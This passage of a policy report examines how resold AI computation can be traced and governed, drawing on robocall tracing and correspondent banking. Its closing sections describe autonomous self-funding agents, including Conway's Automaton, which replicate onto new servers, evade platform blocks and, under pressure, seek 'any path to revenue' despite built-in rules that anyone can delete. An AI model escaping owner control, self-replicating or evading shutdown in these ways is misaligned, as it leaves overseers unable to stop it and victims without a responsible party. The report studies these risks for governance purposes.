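Most existing tools do less than this. OAuth can already record a chain of who acted for whom, according to *Bounded Agents* (2026), but it doesn't calculate and enforce a narrower permission at each step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the connection to the user gets lost. One agent summarises a task for another, which then calls a service with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The service can verify the credential but can't determine on whose behalf the request was made.

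*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) found similar weaknesses in an experiment with Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to communicate. The system did not enforce narrowing, so an agent could pass on broader authority than it had received. The experiment also tested records protected by a shared secret key. The key keeps outsiders from forging records, but any intermediary that holds it can forge them, so the records can't prove which insider made them. A resale chain needs separate keys because the sellers may not trust each other.

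Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a version of the delegated credential for payments, called a "mandate", which is a signed statement that a user has authorised a purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that AP2 uses a hash to tie each mandate to the contents of the transaction, so that nobody can change the order undetected. AP2 also returns a receipt. Other researchers have proposed an addition that stops anyone from using the same mandate twice.

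Spending limits need similar protection. If the firm's agent runs ten copies of itself at once and each one sees the same unspent $50 budget, together they could spend $500. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money against the shared limit before each purchase.

A mandate is good evidence that a buyer authorised a particular purchase, but it doesn't necessarily show what happens next in a resale chain. For example, the pooling agent could buy from the reseller with a mandate from its own operator, and the reseller would learn nothing about the design firm.

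None of these schemes had become a general standard for resale chains by late 2026. AP2 was less widely adopted than x402, according to Hodge. Several proposals for delegated credentials are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes one that records the human origin of an agent's authority in a chain of signatures. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds broad agreement among a few early proposals, but not a settled consensus, that credentials should preserve the chain, narrow at each step and leave evidence for an audit.

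### How quickly can the firm withdraw its authority?

A seller that checks for revocation before each sale will stop serving the agent as soon as the firm revokes its credential, but the firm may not know that it needs to. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers a case in which something has gone wrong with a party higher up the chain, but nobody has revoked the credentials below it. If a thief took over the design firm's agent, the pooling agent could still hold a valid credential and keep buying for the thief. *Agent-ZTA* proposes that warnings about one party in a chain restrict the others before any formal revocation.

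A credential can also expire unless its issuer keeps renewing it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which the issuer must regularly prove that it is still active. If the proofs stop, the credentials below it in the chain lapse within a fixed time. With a five-minute limit, an abandoned agent could keep buying for about five minutes at most, but an honest firm's agents would also be cut off if its server went down for ten minutes. The paper also covers agents that copy or replace themselves. Revoking one such agent's credential may leave another copy or an earlier version running.

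Revocation must also let the pooling agent keep serving its other 299 buyers when one withdraws. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, which revokes a single connection and lets a shared agent keep working as long as another valid authorisation supports it. This is much better than banning a whole account, provided that the pooling agent keeps its buyers' authorisations separate.

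### The chance of a complete trace

If the sellers don't pass credentials along with each request, an investigator has to reconstruct the chain afterwards. In the design firm's case, this takes four records, one for each link between the model provider and the firm. If each record is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a full trace is p⁴.

| Chance that each record is correct | Full trace over four links | Full trace over eight links |
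|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% |
| 0.80 | 41% | 17% |

To trace 95% of requests through four links, each seller's records would have to be correct 98.7% of the time. It would be easier to have the buyer and the seller both keep a record of each sale. If each record is correct 80% of the time, at least one of the two is correct 96% of the time, and the chance of a full trace rises from 41% to 85%.

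These calculations treat failures as accidents, such as a lost log or a mistyped name, so they don't work for dishonest sellers. Suppose one seller in 20 deletes everything and the rest keep perfect records. The average is still 0.95, and investigators could still trace about 81% of buyers who chose their sellers at random. But a buyer who wanted to hide would look for the seller that deletes its records, and investigators would never trace that buyer. A second copy wouldn't help, because the buyer would delete it too.

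One operator may also control several links under different names, so all their records can disappear together. Worse, a dishonest seller can supply a false record that points to an innocent customer. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares ways to prevent false links. The strongest requires both sides to sign each delegation, so someone who steals one agent's key can't forge another company's authorisation, although two accomplices can still sign a false record together.

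Sending credentials with the request solves much of the problem, because the model provider can see that a link is missing and refuse the sale instead of discovering the gap months later. A dishonest pooling agent could still leave out its buyers and present its own credential as though it were the end user. The trace would then lead only to the pooling agent's operator. An investigator would want to identify the buyers too, but the operator is still a far more useful lead than a payment address, since the operator vouched for the request and can be asked to explain it.

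### Forged, rented and shared identities

A credential is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. South and colleagues would let a credential rest on anything from an email account to a robust digital identity. If it rests on a new email address, the signatures prove only that the chain leads back to that address. A seller therefore needs to know how the first person in the chain proved who they were.

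Rented identities are harder to deal with because nothing is forged. A real person passes the check, signs the credential and lets a stranger use it. The people who sold iris scans for less than $30 did roughly this. No cryptographic test can show whether the signer intends to supervise the agent.

A spending limit for each identity would make renting identities less attractive. Suppose a person with a basic identity check could authorise $50 of computation a month across all sellers. A misuser who wanted $10,000 worth in a month would need 200 identities instead of one, which would cost up to $6,000 at $30 each. Companies could undergo fuller checks to get a higher limit. But someone would have to add up each person's purchases from every seller, which raises the same privacy problem as a register of compute rentals.

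Making signers liable for what their agents do would also raise the price of renting an identity, at least from people with something to lose. Liability might do little to deter someone who needs $30 badly enough to sell a face scan.

Many buyers can also share one credential, sometimes innocently, as when a company gives all its agents the same login. A separate identifier for each instance would let a provider distinguish them, but a dishonest pooling agent could fake these as easily as safety identifiers. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* proposes that the software running an agent sign a hash of each output. This prevents anyone from later denying or altering what the agent sent, but the signature can't show that the output was harmless or that one buyer was behind it.

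### What tracing costs in privacy

People have good reasons to use AI anonymously. An employee might ask for help reporting a crime at work, or a patient might ask about an illness. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could threaten people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Identity records can also leak.

A trusted intermediary could keep the buyer's name and tell the seller only that a real person is responsible for the agent. If the agent caused harm, an authorised investigator could ask the intermediary for the name, much as police ask an internet provider who was using an IP address. South and colleagues suggest digital credentials with "selective disclosure", which let people prove one fact about themselves and keep the rest private.

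Both methods would suit a resale chain. A reseller could pass on proof that each buyer had a verified principal without giving its supplier a customer list. But model providers can't link buyers' requests if buyers use a different pseudonym with every seller, and if they use the same one everywhere, companies can combine their records and build a detailed picture of a person's life.

The intermediary could translate between pseudonyms when it has good reason to, but Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request this and under what conditions. Those rules matter more than the cryptography, because whistleblowers would have little protection if the intermediary answered every government request, while refusing them all would make tracing useless.

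For small purchases, the best compromise may be to let agents buy without an ID but limit how much they can buy. Similarly, Chan and colleagues suggest that financial services slow down agents without IDs, but say that these agents should still have access to services. An x402 seller would have to apply the limit to all its anonymous buyers together, because one buyer can create thousands of payment addresses.

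### Who is liable?

Even a perfect trace doesn't settle who must pay for the harm. Agency law determines when a person is bound by the acts of someone working on their behalf, but it may not cover AI agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that AI agents are software and that the law shouldn't treat them as human agents. It proposes using agency law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, for example by building APIs that restrict what an agent can do.

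This doesn't free the owner from responsibility. Desai and Riedl cite the case of Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions.

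So if the pooling agent cheats its buyers, they would probably have a claim against its operator. The case would be harder if the operator had told the agent only to earn money and the agent had started reselling on its own. A court might then ask whether the operator should have foreseen this and supervised the agent better.

Contracts can pass the cost of misuse down the chain. If misuse through the reseller's accounts leads to a $1 million claim against the model provider, the provider's terms may let it recover the money from the reseller, which may have a similar agreement with the pooling agent's operator, and so on. Recovery stops at the first party that signed no such agreement, can't be found or can't pay. In a hidden chain this is likely to happen early, and the loss may then fall on the victim or on whichever company is easiest to sue.

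### European law

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on a "provider", the person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Another company can become the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a rough test for general-purpose models, under which a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

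A reseller that forwards requests unchanged would probably have few duties under these rules. One that retrains an open model to remove its safeguards may also have few, because the retraining takes far less than a third of the original compute. An AI agent that resells computation can't itself be a provider, since the Act's definition covers only people, companies and public bodies. Any duties would fall on the person or company that runs the agent.

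The AI Act doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and supply an AI system.

A revised Product Liability Directive will fill part of this gap. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product even when people use it over the internet. If an injured person can't identify a manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU, a distributor can become liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. This gives sellers a good reason to record who they bought from, but a misuse investigation needs records of who they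 sold to. The directive also protects only individuals, for harms such as injury and damage to private property, so the design firm couldn't use it to recover a business loss.

### The American proposals

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. The Act exists only as a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Its liability rule would cover developers whose models take unintended actions against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes duties for frontier labs but doesn't mention resellers.

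It isn't obvious how the rule would apply to the pooling agent, because the agent runs on one model and sells access to another. If the agent cheated its buyers without being told to, the developer of the model it runs on might be liable. If the operator had told it to cheat, the operator would be the obvious person to sue. If a buyer used the resold model to plan a crime, that would be deliberate misuse by a person, not an unintended action by the model.

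The other two bills focus on what happens before a model's release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier developer as an "entity" operating in interstate or foreign commerce. Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

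Other proposals address intermediaries in more detail. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill summarised by the Senate Judiciary Committee, covers companies that deploy AI systems as well as those that develop them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has published a model law based on strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove negligence. It also offers an alternative based on product liability.

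| Proposal | Who could be liable | Effect on a reseller |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of defective systems, and deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse one | Removing safeguards could make a reseller liable as a developer |
| Strict liability model law | Frontier developers | Exempts distributors and infrastructure providers |
| Product liability model law | Developers, distributors and deployers, jointly | A reseller could owe a victim the full amount, then seek a share from the others |

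None of these proposals would make an AI agent liable. The strict liability model law states that an AI system is not a legal person, and doesn't allow the defence that the system acted on its own. The AI LEAD Act's text, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, defines a deployer as a "person" who uses or operates the system. That would cover the operator of an agent that runs a model and sells its answers. It is less clear that someone "operates" a model when their agent only forwards requests to it.

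A 2025 version of New York's frontier AI bill, published by the State Senate, addresses a different kind of resale, the transfer of all rights in a model. A buyer who acquires those rights, including the right to resell the model, takes over the developer's duties. A reseller of access acquires no such rights, so the duties stay with the developer. The bill's definition of a person includes individuals, companies and groups of people acting together, but not software.

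The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress remove any doubt by assigning liability to a responsible human or company when a model acts without human oversight. This would be a sensible addition to any of the bills, but it would need to specify which human or company, because the developer, the operator of the selling agent and the buyer's principal might each blame the others. Some senators want liability to extend to users as well as makers of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

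Several proposals would also limit contract terms that pass costs down the chain. Both model laws would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others, and the AI LEAD Act would make some waivers unenforceable. A model provider could then no longer rely on a reseller's promise to cover its losses, so it would have more reason to find out who its resellers are.

Joint liability would make tracing less important for victims, because they could recover the full amount from any liable company they found. That company would then have to trace the others to get some of its money back, and would probably ask for better records before the next sale. It might also stop dealing with small resellers, including honest ones, because it would expect to end up paying their share of the damages.

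## Can intermediaries and payment systems be made to enforce the rules?

A telephone carrier often receives a call from a second carrier that got it from a third, and a bank often makes payments for another bank's customers. As with resold computation, many of the companies involved never deal with the end user. Regulators in both industries therefore made each company check the one it deals with directly, and there is now some evidence of how well this works.

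### Tracing a telephone call

An illegal robocall, which plays a recorded or artificial voice to people who haven't agreed to it, may cross half a dozen carriers before it reaches an American phone. The last carrier knows which company handed it the call, but not who made it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, tries to deal with this:

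- Caller authentication: the carrier that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature and a grade. An A means that the carrier knows the customer and that the customer may use the number shown. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C means that it knows only where the call came from.
- Upstream checks: a carrier must take "reasonable and effective steps" to make sure that the carriers it accepts calls from aren't sending it large amounts of illegal traffic.
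- Tracing: carriers must help investigators find the source of a suspicious call.
- Removal: every carrier must register in the Robocall Mitigation Database and file a plan for preventing illegal calls. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't in it.

The Industry Traceback Group, which telecoms companies run under FCC supervision, does the tracing. It first asks the carrier whose customer received the call. That carrier looks up who sent it the call and enters the name in an online portal. The group then asks the named carrier, and repeats the process until it finds the carrier where the call began or reaches a dead end. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each carrier, but carriers now have to reply within 24 hours. Bercu told Congress that traces which used to take months now take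 hours or days (*Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, 2025).

In 2024, the Industry Traceback Group (2025) traced 3,606 suspected robocalls through an average of 4.9 hops. In 69% of completed traces, which exclude those that reached a dead end, the carrier warned the caller or cut them off, down from 84% in 2023. A few thousand traces can matter because each represents a campaign that may have made millions of calls.

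Some carriers claim they can't find the traced call in their records, and others pretend to be a different company. When a company doesn't cooperate, the group now assigns responsibility to the carrier that named it. This is a good way to deal with sellers that delete their records, a problem that better record-keeping alone can't solve. If the pooling agent in the design firm's chain had deleted its logs, the reseller that supplied it would have to answer for the missing buyer, and would therefore have a reason to avoid customers that keep no logs.

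### Did unlawful calls fall?

Congress strengthened these measures with a law called the TRACED Act at the end of 2019. Bercu, who runs the tracing group, gives these figures:

| Measure | Earlier level | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission | 4.5 million in 2017 | Down more than 70% |
| Complaints to the FCC about unwanted calls | Over 230,000 in 2018 | Down more than 77% |
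| Scam robocalls, as counted by the call-blocking company YouMail | Peak in March 2021 | About 50% lower |

The improvement is large, but it hasn't been steady. The FCC received 26% more complaints about sales calls to people on the national Do Not Call list in 2024 than in 2023, while complaints about falsified caller ID fell by 8%. Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) reports that Do Not Call complaints rose again in fiscal year 2025, to 2.6 million, although robocall complaints remained far below their 2017 peak. YouMail's counts, reported by Telecompetitor, show 18% fewer robocalls in January 2026 than a year earlier, but they include lawful calls such as appointment reminders.

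It's hard to say how much of the fall came from tracing, because carriers were also blocking and signing more calls. There is better evidence that cutting off the supply works. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026) describes a campaign that made more than five billion calls about car warranties in three months. After the FCC ordered all US carriers to act against it, the calls fell by 80% within 24 hours. Rupy may not be impartial, since he is a telecoms lawyer who helped develop the tracing group, but such a sudden drop is hard to explain without the order.

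Fines have been less effective. In 2024, the FCC fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million for robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice, then referred the fine to the Justice Department when he didn't pay. Neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any penalties under the robocall laws that year.

Signatures have also been less reliable than the system's designers hoped. Kramer's calls carried an A grade from the carrier Lingo Telecom, though the number shown belonged to someone else. One company told the FCC that 89.4% of calls from the ten biggest sources of robocalls had an A grade. The carrier assigns the grade, so a dishonest carrier can give its customers the best one. A hidden reseller of computation could vouch for its buyers in the same way.

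Carriers also have a financial reason to overlook bad customers, because they earn money on every call. In an analysis that the call-services company ZipDX sent to the FCC, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls. Other carriers kept accepting traffic from such carriers even after repeated traces had identified them as a source of scams.

### Removing a carrier and keeping it out

The FCC (2025) removed 185 carriers from its database in early August 2025, all of which had appeared in a trace. Later that month, it removed more than 1,200 others, not all of which had appeared in a trace, for failing to keep their filings accurate. Carriers in both groups can return only with the agency's approval.

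Removing a carrier works poorly when its owners can start another. Bercu describes people who set up a shell company, use it to send illegal calls, abandon it when someone notices, and return under another name. The tracing group found an average of 30 or more new carriers a month in 2025, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. Some had filed in the database under stolen identities.

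The FCC proposed stricter checks in 2026. Before serving another carrier, a company would have to collect the names of everyone who owned at least 10% of that carrier, verify its address, and ask whether other carriers had refused to serve it. The company would also have to monitor the carrier's traffic and act on warning signs. The FCC argues that thorough checks are more practical for carriers than for callers, because its database lists only 10,872 carriers while Americans have 471 million phone connections. The same argument applies to computation as long as there are far fewer resellers than buyers, which would no longer be true if every agent with spare computation became a seller.

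A separate FCC proposal would make the first carrier verify its customers, with a penalty for each illegal call, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026).

The FCC (2026) has also considered limiting the length of the chain. Most of its robocall investigations involve phone numbers that companies have resold more than once. In March 2026, the FCC asked whether to bar resellers from supplying numbers to anyone except their own end users, and whether to make the original holder and the reseller jointly responsible for violations. It also asked whether the limit would be legal, because it has long treated bans on reselling ordinary phone services as unfair to competitors.

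Limiting the resale of computation to one level would make tracing much easier. A model provider could sell through OpenRouter, but OpenRouter couldn't supply an app that sold answers to its own users. The limit would shut down many honest businesses to get rid of resellers that already ignore the rules. Making the provider's direct customer responsible for everyone below it seems better, because an honest app could stay in business as long as it kept records.

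### Where the telephone comparison fails

When a request for a model's answer is resold, each company in the chain knows who sent it the request. If the model provider notices a dangerous request, investigators can trace it back one seller at a time, as they can with a phone call.

But people usually notice the harm outside the chain of companies that sold the computation. A phone call reaches its victim directly, so the victim's carrier has a record that an investigator can start from. If a criminal uses a model to write a scam email, however, the victim's email company has no record of the model provider or the resellers. The investigator first has to find out which model wrote the email, and may never succeed.

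Carriers can also match a call by its number and time without listening to it. A reseller of computation, however, can rewrite a request, combine it with others or answer it with a stored response, so there may be no single record to follow.

Most importantly, calls to American phones have to go through the American phone network, and the FCC can tell every carrier on that network to refuse a company's calls, but a buyer of computation can use a seller anywhere on the internet. No regulator keeps a list of sellers that every other seller must check, and a country that created one couldn't make foreign sellers use it.

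Even if such a list existed, the FCC's procedure would be too slow for agents, since a selling agent might last only an afternoon. The FCC notifies the carrier, gives it a last chance to comply, and then orders the carriers that take its calls to stop. Those carriers don't have to stop until 30 days after the order.

### Banks that serve other banks' customers

Suppose a shop in Samoa needs to pay an American supplier in dollars. Its local bank probably has no branch in the United States, so it keeps an account with a larger bank, called a correspondent, that can make the payment. The correspondent knows the Samoan bank but may know almost nothing about the shop.

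The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, requires the correspondent to find out what business the local bank does, how well its government supervises it and how good its controls are. Senior managers must approve the relationship, and the correspondent may not serve a shell bank, which has neither a physical presence nor a supervised parent group. The correspondent doesn't generally have to identify the local bank's customers. But if those customers can use its account directly, it must satisfy itself that the local bank has checked them and can supply the records on request.

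American law also lets the government get information from further down the chain by demanding records from a foreign bank that has an account with an American one. If the foreign bank refuses and doesn't challenge the demand in court, the government can order the American bank to close the account within ten business days. A similar rule could make a cloud company drop a foreign reseller that refused to identify a buyer in a serious case. The reseller wouldn't have to hand over its whole customer list in advance.

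These checks have failed badly when the local bank was dishonest. Danske Bank's branch in Estonia moved about $160 billion through American banks for high-risk foreign customers between 2007 and 2016. Danske pleaded guilty in 2022 to deceiving those banks about its controls. The branch had an office, a licence and a respected parent company, so it was far easier to investigate than a reseller that exists only as a payment address.

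Nobody has a good measure of how much crime correspondent checks prevent. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. That figure is discouraging, but it reflects all anti-laundering rules rather than correspondent checks alone, and it leaves out criminals who never tried because they expected a bank to refuse them.

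The harm is easier to see. The number of active correspondent links fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, with small countries in the Pacific and the Caribbean among the worst hit. Banks call this "de-risking". Fear of penalties was an important reason, though weak profits also contributed. Suppose a correspondent earns $100,000 a year from a small bank and sees a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $500 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000 a year, so the correspondent will close the account even if the small bank is almost certainly honest.

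A model provider facing heavy liability for resold access could likewise drop all resellers in a country where checks are difficult. Some of the resellers' customers would then turn to hidden sellers, as Chinese developers did. A safe harbour, which protects a company from penalties if it carries out specified checks, would reduce the incentive to drop whole groups. The company should still lose that protection if it ignores obvious signs of abuse.

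Banks have two advantages that sellers of computation lack. Money stays in an account, where a court can seize it, but a buyer uses up computation as soon as the seller delivers it. Most large international dollar payments also pass through a bank that American authorities can reach. Model answers don't have to pass through any comparable intermediary when a buyer can run an open-weight model on processors in another country.

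### Freezing an agent's money

USDC is the closest thing to the dollar system in agent trade. Hodge found that it accounted for 99.6% of the value of x402 payments, and nearly every seller in the catalogue asked for it. One American company, Circle, issues USDC and can block any address from sending or receiving it. In August 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC held at addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of cryptocurrency, after the US Treasury sanctioned it.

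Circle's policy allows it to block an address to comply with the law or a valid legal order, or to protect the security of the USDC network. Breaking a model provider's terms isn't enough on its own, so Anthropic would probably need a court order to freeze a reseller's money. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze their coins and to obey lawful orders to do so. It takes effect by January 2027. An order must identify the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity", which rules out a general order to freeze the coins of all unlawful resellers.

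Suppose a court orders Circle to block the pooling agent's address. If the agent earns $240 a day and moves its money every hour, the block will freeze about $10. The agent can then create another address for free, and its server will give buyers the new one. Circle could follow the money on the public ledger and block the next address too, but it would need legal grounds each time.

A freeze is more useful against someone who has built up a large balance. It also helps when sellers try to turn their USDC into ordinary money, since most will use an exchange that has checked their identity. The exchange can give investigators a name, which is often more useful to them than the $10.

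If Circle blocked agents often, sellers could ask for payment in another currency. About $210,000 of the x402 payments that Hodge studied already used one. Tether, the largest stablecoin, would offer little protection because its issuer also freezes addresses. Nobody can freeze ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, but its price moves so much that a seller could lose its profit before paying its supplier. Switching would be technically easy but inconvenient, so sellers with honest customers might not bother.

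### Facilitators, marketplaces and chip owners

The facilitator that submits an x402 payment can act sooner than Circle, since it receives the payment before it goes through. It could check both addresses against a list of known misusers and refuse to submit the payment if either is on it. It could also limit how many payments a new address can make in a day, without human review. But x402 doesn't require a particular facilitator. A seller refused by one facilitator can use another, or submit payments itself for a fraction of a cent each.

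Marketplaces and catalogues control whether buyers can find a seller. They could require sellers to have a verified owner and pass regular audits, and remove those that don't. Removal would most affect new agents looking for a cheap supplier, and would matter much less to buyers who already have the seller's web address. A marketplace has more power if it also handles payments, because a removed seller then loses its income as well as its listing.

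Chip owners are the hardest to avoid, since every answer has to be computed on somebody's processors. They can switch off those processors whatever currency the buyer used. But they are the furthest from the buyer. The owner of the chips behind the pooling agent's answers couldn't cut off one of the agent's 300 buyers without help from the model provider, the reseller and the agent. Chip owners are therefore better placed to enforce limits on large amounts of computation, as under the November 2026 export rule, than to stop one person's misuse. They have no control over someone who runs a small open-weight model on a gaming computer.

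### Markets designed for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose building separate markets rather than adding controls to existing ones. In these "sandboxes", agents would have to follow safety rules to trade. A completely sealed sandbox would be safe but of little use, so theirs would be "permeable", with monitored connections to the outside world. Agents would get outside data through approved channels, and people would check important actions before they took effect.

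The sandbox might also have its own currency. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that this would partly protect the human economy from a crash in the agents' market, and that people could oversee conversions between this currency and ordinary money. For resold computation, conversion would be a natural point for identity checks, because sellers would have to convert their profits to spend them in the human economy.

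Several of their rules address problems that telephone regulators and banks have struggled with:

- Identity and audit: each agent has a verified legal owner, and a ledger that nobody can alter records its transactions and decisions.
- Reputation: agents with a good record get more access, and the market quickly blocks those that break its rules.
- Collateral: an agent deposits money before it takes on high-stakes work, and loses the deposit if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
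- Limits on trade: automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop activity when transactions surge or one group of agents takes too much of the computing power. Limits can also apply when an agent creates new agents unusually fast.

Collateral is the most promising of these for resale because it makes starting again expensive. Suppose a reseller can earn $3,000 from abusive buyers and has a 30% chance of being caught and losing its deposit. A deposit of more than $10,000 would make the abuse unprofitable on average. Buying a new identity for $30 wouldn't help, since each identity would need its own deposit.

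The same deposit could be a serious burden for a small honest seller. At $2 per chip-hour, the Danish start-up that sells the night hours of eight H100s would earn about $5,760 a month, so it would have to lock up nearly two months' sales. It might also lose the deposit because of something a buyer did. A resale market would need to decide which checks count as reasonable care and let sellers appeal the AI overseer's decisions. Otherwise, a competitor could ruin a seller by sending it abusive requests and then reporting them.

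Reputation is easier to fake. An operator with hundreds of wallets can buy from its own agent, leave good reviews and build a long record at little cost. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to detect circular payments, and also discuss a tiny tax on each transaction. A tax of a tenth of a cent would have added $27,000 to the cost of the 27 million payments that three x402 wallets made to themselves, but would add only 5% to the price of a two-cent answer.

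Tomašev and colleagues present these rules as proposals and call for prototypes, starting with narrow, well-defined uses. Until someone runs good trials, the closest evidence comes from rules for human markets. American stock exchanges used circuit breakers four times in March 2020 and reopened each time without a collapse. China introduced a version in January 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped. Agents could react the same way, and much faster. Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding the monitoring system's details from agents, but an agent could still learn roughly where a limit was by testing it.

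### Would agents go elsewhere?

An agent that wants to avoid deposits, taxes and audits can trade in a market without them. Even an honest agent may leave if its principal has told it to find the lowest price. Tomašev and colleagues recognise part of this problem, which is that safer agents could lose business to careless ones because safety checks take time and money. They suggest certifying safe agents so that buyers will pay more for them. This could work for a hospital that would be liable for bad advice, but probably not for a buyer that wants to avoid attention.

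Telephone rules made internet-based calling harder for scammers but did not stop them, although switching methods could be expensive. Some moved to SIM boxes, devices that make thousands of calls look as if they come from ordinary mobile phones. According to Bercu, SIM boxes cost more to run and usually need someone in the United States, whom the police can arrest. Rupy reports that other criminals hacked the phone systems of real businesses. Many scammers also switched from mass calling to live calls to carefully chosen victims, and Americans' fraud losses rose by 25% to 30% in 2024.

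The number of agents that would leave a regulated market for computation depends on what they could buy outside it. If model providers sold their best models only through regulated markets, a buyer who left would have to use a weaker model or find a hidden reseller. That reseller would need accounts inside the regulated market, where it would risk losing its deposit. An agent would have no such reason to stay for work that an open-weight model can do equally well.

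A single marketplace can't solve this problem by being strict. Tomašev and colleagues point out that how separate an agent economy is from the human one depends on everyone's choices together, so no single company or government controls it. Each marketplace can attract sellers by asking for a smaller deposit than its rivals. A common minimum deposit would prevent this only if the large model providers and chip owners refused to supply markets that ignored it, and each of them would lose sales by refusing first.

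## What if no person stands behind the agent that buys?

Identity checks and liability rules work because an agent's owner has something to lose. But the person who launched an agent may have abandoned it, may be hiding behind a payment address, or may have lost control of it. A seller usually can't tell these cases apart.

An absent owner matters less if the agent still depends on that owner's money, because it stops when the card expires. An agent that earns its own money could carry on. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence:

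- Level 1: a sponsor supplies the agent's accounts and computation, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
- Level 2: the agent holds money and earns enough to cover its costs, but its host can still shut it down.
- Level 3: the agent also sets up copies on other machines faster than providers remove them.
- Level 4: the agent also changes its methods and code when platforms try to block it.

### Conway's Automaton

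In February 2026, a developer known as Sigil announced software meant to create such agents. Conway Research explains how it works in *Automaton*, the description in the project's code repository. A person starts the program, writes the agent's first instruction and enters a "creator" payment address. The program generates a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to get an API key from Conway. The agent then decides what to do, acts and checks the result in a continuous loop.

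The agent rents Linux servers and buys model answers from a service called Conway Cloud. It pays in stablecoins and needs no human to set up an account. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, confirms that Conway advertises the service as requiring no identity checks, but adds that nobody had yet verified whether it worked at meaningful scale.

When the agent's balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. It stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent with money to spare can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a "child" with its own instructions.

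The software has three built-in rules, ranked by priority. The agent must never harm people, must earn money only through honest work, and must never deceive. The first rule takes priority over the agent's own survival. The agent can rewrite much of its own code but not these rules, and its creator can inspect every change. But the code is open, so anyone who downloads it can delete the rules before starting an agent. The design also creates a conflict, because an agent that is almost out of money looks for "any path to revenue" while the rules forbid spam and scams.

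An Automaton starts with a creator and becomes ownerless only if that person disappears or can't be found. Even then, it has a supplier. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* reports that the agents get their model answers through a closed server, which Conway controls and which holds the keys to the models.

The repository supports this description but doesn't prove it. Each agent receives a Conway key, pays with Conway credits and can use closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Someone must have an account to buy access to those models, and it is most likely Conway. If so, Conway is an identifiable reseller. Anthropic could cut off every Automaton that gets Claude through Conway by closing Conway's access, though it would need Conway's help to single out one agent. Conway could also switch off an agent's server.

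An operator could change the code to use other suppliers. Qu and colleagues note that OpenRouter, for example, accepts cryptocurrency. But the agent would still be buying from a reseller that is an identifiable company.

### Has any agent covered its costs?

In Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a funding request, a developer in Poland reports giving an agent 21.50 USDC and a server in August 2026 and telling it to pay for itself. A month later it had made $1.11. The developer puts the server's cost at about $10 a day and the shortfall at 125 times the agent's income. At that daily rate, however, a month of server time would cost about $300, making the shortfall about 270 times the agent's income.

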